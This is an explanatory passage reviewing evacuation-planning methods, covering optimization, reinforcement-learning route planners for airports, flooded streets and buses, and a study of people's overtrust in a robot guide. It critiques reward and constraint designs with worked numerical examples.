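The evacuation time is shortest when A and B take equally long to clear, at n = 190. With 190 people at A and 110 at B, everyone is out after 115 seconds, compared with 135 seconds for an even split.

Suppose smoke fills the hall after 120 seconds. Each person's shortest route takes 20 seconds, but only 200 people can get through A before the smoke arrives, so 100 are still inside. A planner that checks each route separately against the time limit would miss this, so the limit has to apply to the joint plan, including the queues.

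Conventional optimization can handle such limits. *Mathematical Programming for Optimal Evacuation in Industrial Facilities* (Cerrone, Paolucci and Sciomachen, 2026) uses a network that includes time, like the one that lets Dijkstra's algorithm use a fire forecast, and caps the number of people who can start along each link in each time step. A linear program then minimizes the sum of everyone's exit times, plus a very large penalty for each person who cannot get out in time.

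They tested the method on a model of a two-storey industrial building with five exits, using steps of about 12 seconds. Evacuating 50 people took seven steps, or 84 seconds, and 100 people took 12 steps, or 144 seconds. With a limit of five steps, 14 of the 50 people could not get out, but doubling the capacity of every link got everyone out. A laptop calculated the plans for 50 and 100 people in less than a second each, so a learned crowd planner needs to be compared with this kind of program.

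### Learning to leave an airport terminal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Airport Emergency Evacuation Using Asynchronous Advantage Actor–Critic* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two learning algorithms on a simulated section of an airport's ground floor. The section is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each about 0.7 metres wide. At each step, an agent can stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The threat is either a bomb at a fixed place or a fire that spreads at random but cannot pass through walls.

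One of the algorithms was a deep Q-network (DQN), the type that SafeStep uses. The other, asynchronous advantage actor–critic (A3C), runs several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the simulator, and combines their experience in one shared policy. The study used four learners, which do not represent four evacuees in the same building.

A3C trains an "actor", which gives the probability of each move, and a "critic", which predicts the return V from each state. After a move, it calculates

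advantage = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 150 from the current state and 160 from the next, and the move gives a reward of −0.1. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 8.3, so A3C makes that move more likely in future.

With one evacuee and a fixed bomb, evacuation took an average of 22.32 seconds with A3C, 44 per cent less than the 39.75 seconds with DQN. A3C reached a stable strategy after 100 to 200 training episodes, and DQN after 200 to 300. Zhou and colleagues repeated each training run at least 50 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

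However, it is unclear what these times measure. The results section presents them as evacuation times, but the discussion describes them as the time each algorithm needed to reach a solution. The averages also seem to include early training episodes, so part of the gap may reflect faster learning rather than a better final route. The study has no conventional baseline such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which could find the shortest path around a fixed bomb without training.

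When the threat was a spreading fire, A3C again learned faster, but the performance of both algorithms fluctuated throughout training. Zhou and colleagues give no average evacuation times for this case.

With several evacuees, a fixed rule much like a post-shield overrode any move that would have made two of them collide. A3C learned faster than DQN and spread people more evenly among the exits, which shortened their walks. The rule prevents collisions but doesn't limit the queue at a door. The study reports learning curves for groups but not their evacuation times.

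Training failed to converge in the case closest to a real emergency, which had several evacuees and a spreading fire. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the collision rule, which limited what the agents could learn about cooperating.

The reward is also a weak safeguard. An agent earns 200 for reaching an exit, loses 20 for touching the threat and loses 0.1 per step. Suppose an agent is about to reach an exit, but avoiding the threat would add ten steps, or seven metres. Discounting cuts the exit reward from 200 to 181 and the extra steps lose another point, so the detour reduces the agent's return by as much as touching the threat. If contact ends the episode, the agent also loses the exit reward, but a 9 per cent chance of contact would still be no worse for its expected return than the detour.

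Zhou and colleagues also tried a penalty of 80 but found that it made learning unstable and the agents too cautious. Smoother training is a poor reason to reduce the penalty for touching a fire. The researchers recorded how often agents touched the threat but do not report the figures, so the study provides evidence about speed but very little about safety.

### Driving out of a flooded city

In *A reinforcement learning-based routing algorithm for large street networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called ReinforceRouting to guide a vehicle through flooded streets. At each intersection, the agent can turn left, go straight on or turn right. If there is no road in one of these directions, a mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. For example, if the policy rates all three directions equally but there is no road straight ahead, left and right get 50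 per cent each. The mask does not block flooded streets, so avoiding them depends on what the agent learns.

The agent earns 1 for reaching its destination. At every step, it also receives a flood penalty:

r = min(0, max(C, log₂(d / T)))

Here d is the distance to the nearest point with more than 9 centimetres of water, and T is the distance beyond which the penalty is zero. C, which lies between −1 and 0, is the largest penalty allowed. Li and colleagues assume that water spreads at 1 metre per second and that people have ten minutes to evacuate, which implies that T is 600 metres.

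With C = −1, the agent's penalty is 0 at 600 metres from the flood, 0.5 at 424 metres and 1 at 300 metres. It stays at 1 from there to the water, so the agent receives the same penalty for driving into a flooded intersection as for passing a dry one 300 metres away. Suppose a short cut passes through three flooded intersections, while a dry detour passes through six intersections within 300 metres of the flood. The total penalty is 3 for the short cut and 6 for the detour, so the agent is penalised less for driving through the water.

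Li and colleagues nevertheless report that their policy did not drive through flooded points in tests. This may be partly because the agent also learned to imitate routes from a conventional algorithm that the team had designed for floods.

The safety score is the average distance from the intersections on a route to the nearest flooded point. The Houston tests used flood data from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and the New York tests used residents' calls to the city's 311 service line.

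| City | Intersections | Dijkstra's algorithm | ReinforceRouting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 72,486 | 1,798 m | 1,964 m | +9% |
| New York | 81,099 | 1,450 m | 1,663 m | +15% |

These margins are modest, and the comparison favours ReinforceRouting because the baseline searched for short routes rather than safe ones. It would be fairer to compare ReinforceRouting with Dijkstra's algorithm run on a map without the flooded streets, or with the algorithm that the agent imitated.

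Ranking evacuation routes by average distance from the water can also favour a route with a deadly stretch of road. A route with nine intersections 2,200 metres from the water and one under water averages 1,980 metres, so it ranks above a route that stays 1,900 metres away throughout. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes a safer way to rank routes. Every route must first meet a minimum safety level, and the score then balances its least safe link against the average.

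The reward also has no term for road capacity. Suppose 6,000 cars leave one district, and the policy sends them all along a dry road that can carry 1,500 cars an hour. The last car enters that road after four hours, and by then the water may have reached the queue, even if each route looked safe when the policy recommended it.

### Buses that have to be back in time

Buses can reduce such queues because one bus can replace dozens of cars. In *GREAT-EER*, Lischka and Kulcsár (2026) trained a policy to plan routes for a small fleet of buses that collect people, take them to a shelter and go out again if there is time. The goal is to bring in as many people as possible before a deadline, and they assume that everyone else leaves by car.

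The policy chooses one stop at a time. A mask gives a stop zero probability unless it meets three conditions:

- No bus has already visited it.
- The people waiting there fit in the remaining seats.
- Time used so far + drive to the stop + drive from there to the shelter ≤ time limit.

Suppose a bus must reach the shelter within 60 minutes and has used 41. A stop 9 minutes away and 12 minutes from the shelter would bring the total to 62 minutes, so the mask excludes it. A stop 6 minutes away and 10 minutes from the shelter would bring it to 57, so the bus may go there. Some stops also have a latest pickup time.

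Returning to the shelter is always permitted as the safe fallback. If the travel times are correct, every permitted stop leaves enough time to return by the deadline, so the deadline is a hard constraint. Computing the mask takes only simple sums, while a shield has to calculate its mask from a model of the hazards.

Lischka and Kulcsár tested the policy on a map of San Francisco, with 100 pickup points in each problem and one to five people at each point. The table shows one example with three 50-seat buses and a 90-minute limit. Gurobi is a commercial optimization program, and the greedy rule always picks the stop with the most people per minute of driving.

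| Method | People evacuated by bus | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 85.5% | 0.003 s |
| Gurobi | 88.2% | 24 hours |
| Learned policy | 94.4% | 1 s |
| Gurobi, starting from the learned plan | 95.1% | 10 minutes |

This is a stronger test of learning than the airport and flood studies, because the competing optimizer had the same information and far more computing time. On smaller problems with 20 pickup points, Gurobi usually did slightly better than the policy when given up to 30 minutes per problem. With one 40-seat bus and half an hour, for example, Gurobi evacuated 69.6 per cent of people and the policy 68.2 per cent. Learning therefore seems most useful when the problem is too large for the optimizer to solve in time.

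The policy also outperformed the greedy rule when roads were blocked. Lischka and Kulcsár closed an area that would normally contain about 20 pickup points and placed all 100 points outside it. With two buses and one hour, the policy evacuated 84 per cent of people and the greedy rule evacuated 72 per cent.

Whether a bus meets its deadline depends on the travel times, which the model calculates from distances and speed limits. These times do not increase as more people drive, even though the buses are meant to reduce congestion. The model also leaves out boarding time. If three people board at each stop, filling 50 seats takes about 17 stops. At 30 seconds per stop, boarding would add more than eight minutes, so a bus could miss a deadline that the mask appeared to guarantee.

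### When a late plan scores zero

Lischka and Kulcsár also trained a version for uncertain travel times. In this version, the mask uses expected times, so a bus can go to a permitted stop and still return late. If a bus returns late, the whole plan earns zero reward, however many people the bus collected.

This rule discourages risk but does not cap it. Suppose one plan saves 100 people but has a 10 per cent chance of overrunning, while another is certain to save 85. Their expected rewards are

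risky plan: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

certain plan: 85

The agent learns to choose the risky plan, and would do so at any risk of overrunning below 15 per cent. A chance constraint that capped that risk at 1 per cent would reject the plan.

A larger penalty for overruns could change this choice, but the size needed would depend on the risk, as it did with the truck on the blind bend.

Zero is also the wrong score for many late returns. A bus that never leaves the shelter scores zero too, but the people it would have picked up can still drive away, while people on a late bus may be trapped on the road as the fire or flood approaches. A bus that returns one minute late also scores zero, even though it probably saves everyone on board.

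The test simulated 100 evacuations, each with one 50-seat bus and a one-hour limit. Actual travel times were within 10 per cent of the expected time in 95 per cent of cases, and one pickup point in five had nobody waiting. The policy that chose each stop during the trip never exceeded the limit. Fixed plans that the computer had selected as the best of many candidates exceeded it 15 times, and fixed plans made without that selection exceeded it nine times. Lischka and Kulcsár suspect that the selected plans were more fragile because they used more of the available time.

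The result is good evidence for adjusting the route during the trip but weaker evidence for learning, because an optimizer could also recalculate the route at each stop, and the study does not test this. Even with no overruns in 100 trips, the true overrun rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Delays on different legs of a trip may also be more closely correlated in reality than in simulation. Suppose a bus trip has 20 legs of three minutes each. If the delays are independent, they largely cancel out, and the total time is within about 80 seconds of the expected hour in 95 per cent of trips. But if a traffic jam makes every leg 10 per cent slower, the bus is six minutes late.

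The version for uncertain travel times plans for only one bus. A fleet would need a joint limit on the risk that any bus returns late. If each of four buses has an independent 2 per cent risk of returning late, the chance that at least one does is nearly 8 per cent. The risks may not be independent, however, because a traffic jam could delay all four buses.

### Whether people follow the guidance

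Evacuation plans also depend on whether people follow instructions. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a staged fire, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without revealing the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a conference room. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

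The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway the participants had entered through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. In further trials, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Some participants still followed it when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

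This is striking evidence of overtrust, but it comes from a small group in one building. Even when all 26 people in a sample obey, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as 11 per cent. Following the robot to the back exit was also a less serious mistake than heading for a blocked room, because the back exit led outside.

People can also trust guidance too little. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay in a building when a fire alarm sounds, and sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Based on those simulations, a designer would have expected far more people to ignore the robot than did in the staged fire.

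The hall with two exits shows how both kinds of behaviour can change a simulated result. Suppose exit B may be locked, and people who find it locked need 80 seconds to walk to exit A. The table compares a correct plan with a faulty one that sends everyone to the locked exit. In the two cases where people disobey, 30 per cent of those sent to B go to A instead.

| Guidance | Response | Time to empty the hall | Still inside when smoke fills it at 120 s |
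|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone goes to A | 170 s | 100 |
| Correct: 190 to A, 110 to B | Everyone obeys | 115 s | 0 |
| Correct: 190 to A, 110 to B | 33 people disobey | 132 s | 23 |
| Faulty: everyone to B, which is locked | Everyone obeys | 290 s | 300 |
| Faulty: everyone to B, which is locked | 90 people disobey | 245 s | 210 |

A simulation that assumes perfect obedience and correct guidance would produce only the second row, in which everyone gets out. Disobedience worsens the outcome when the plan is correct but saves 90 people when it is faulty. Researchers therefore need to know how often people obey and how often the guidance is wrong to estimate the benefit of a guidance system.

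Recent planning studies cover only part of this. Zhou and colleagues' airport simulation leaves out panic, hesitation and people who stay with their group. Lischka and Kulcsár's policy allows for people who drive instead of waiting for the bus, but in the model their cars do not slow the traffic. Such drivers could have a large effect on the forecast. If a plan would evacuate 95 per cent of residents by bus but one in five of them drives instead, the buses carry only 76 per cent, and the extra cars add to the traffic the buses must get through.

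Cerrone and colleagues use sensors to locate people and recalculate the plan when they leave their assigned routes. This can correct for disobedience if the sensors work and people receive the new instructions in time. It does less to prevent harm from overtrust. If the system has no information that exit B is locked and sends people there, those who obey stay on their assigned routes, so the system doesn't recalculate the plan.
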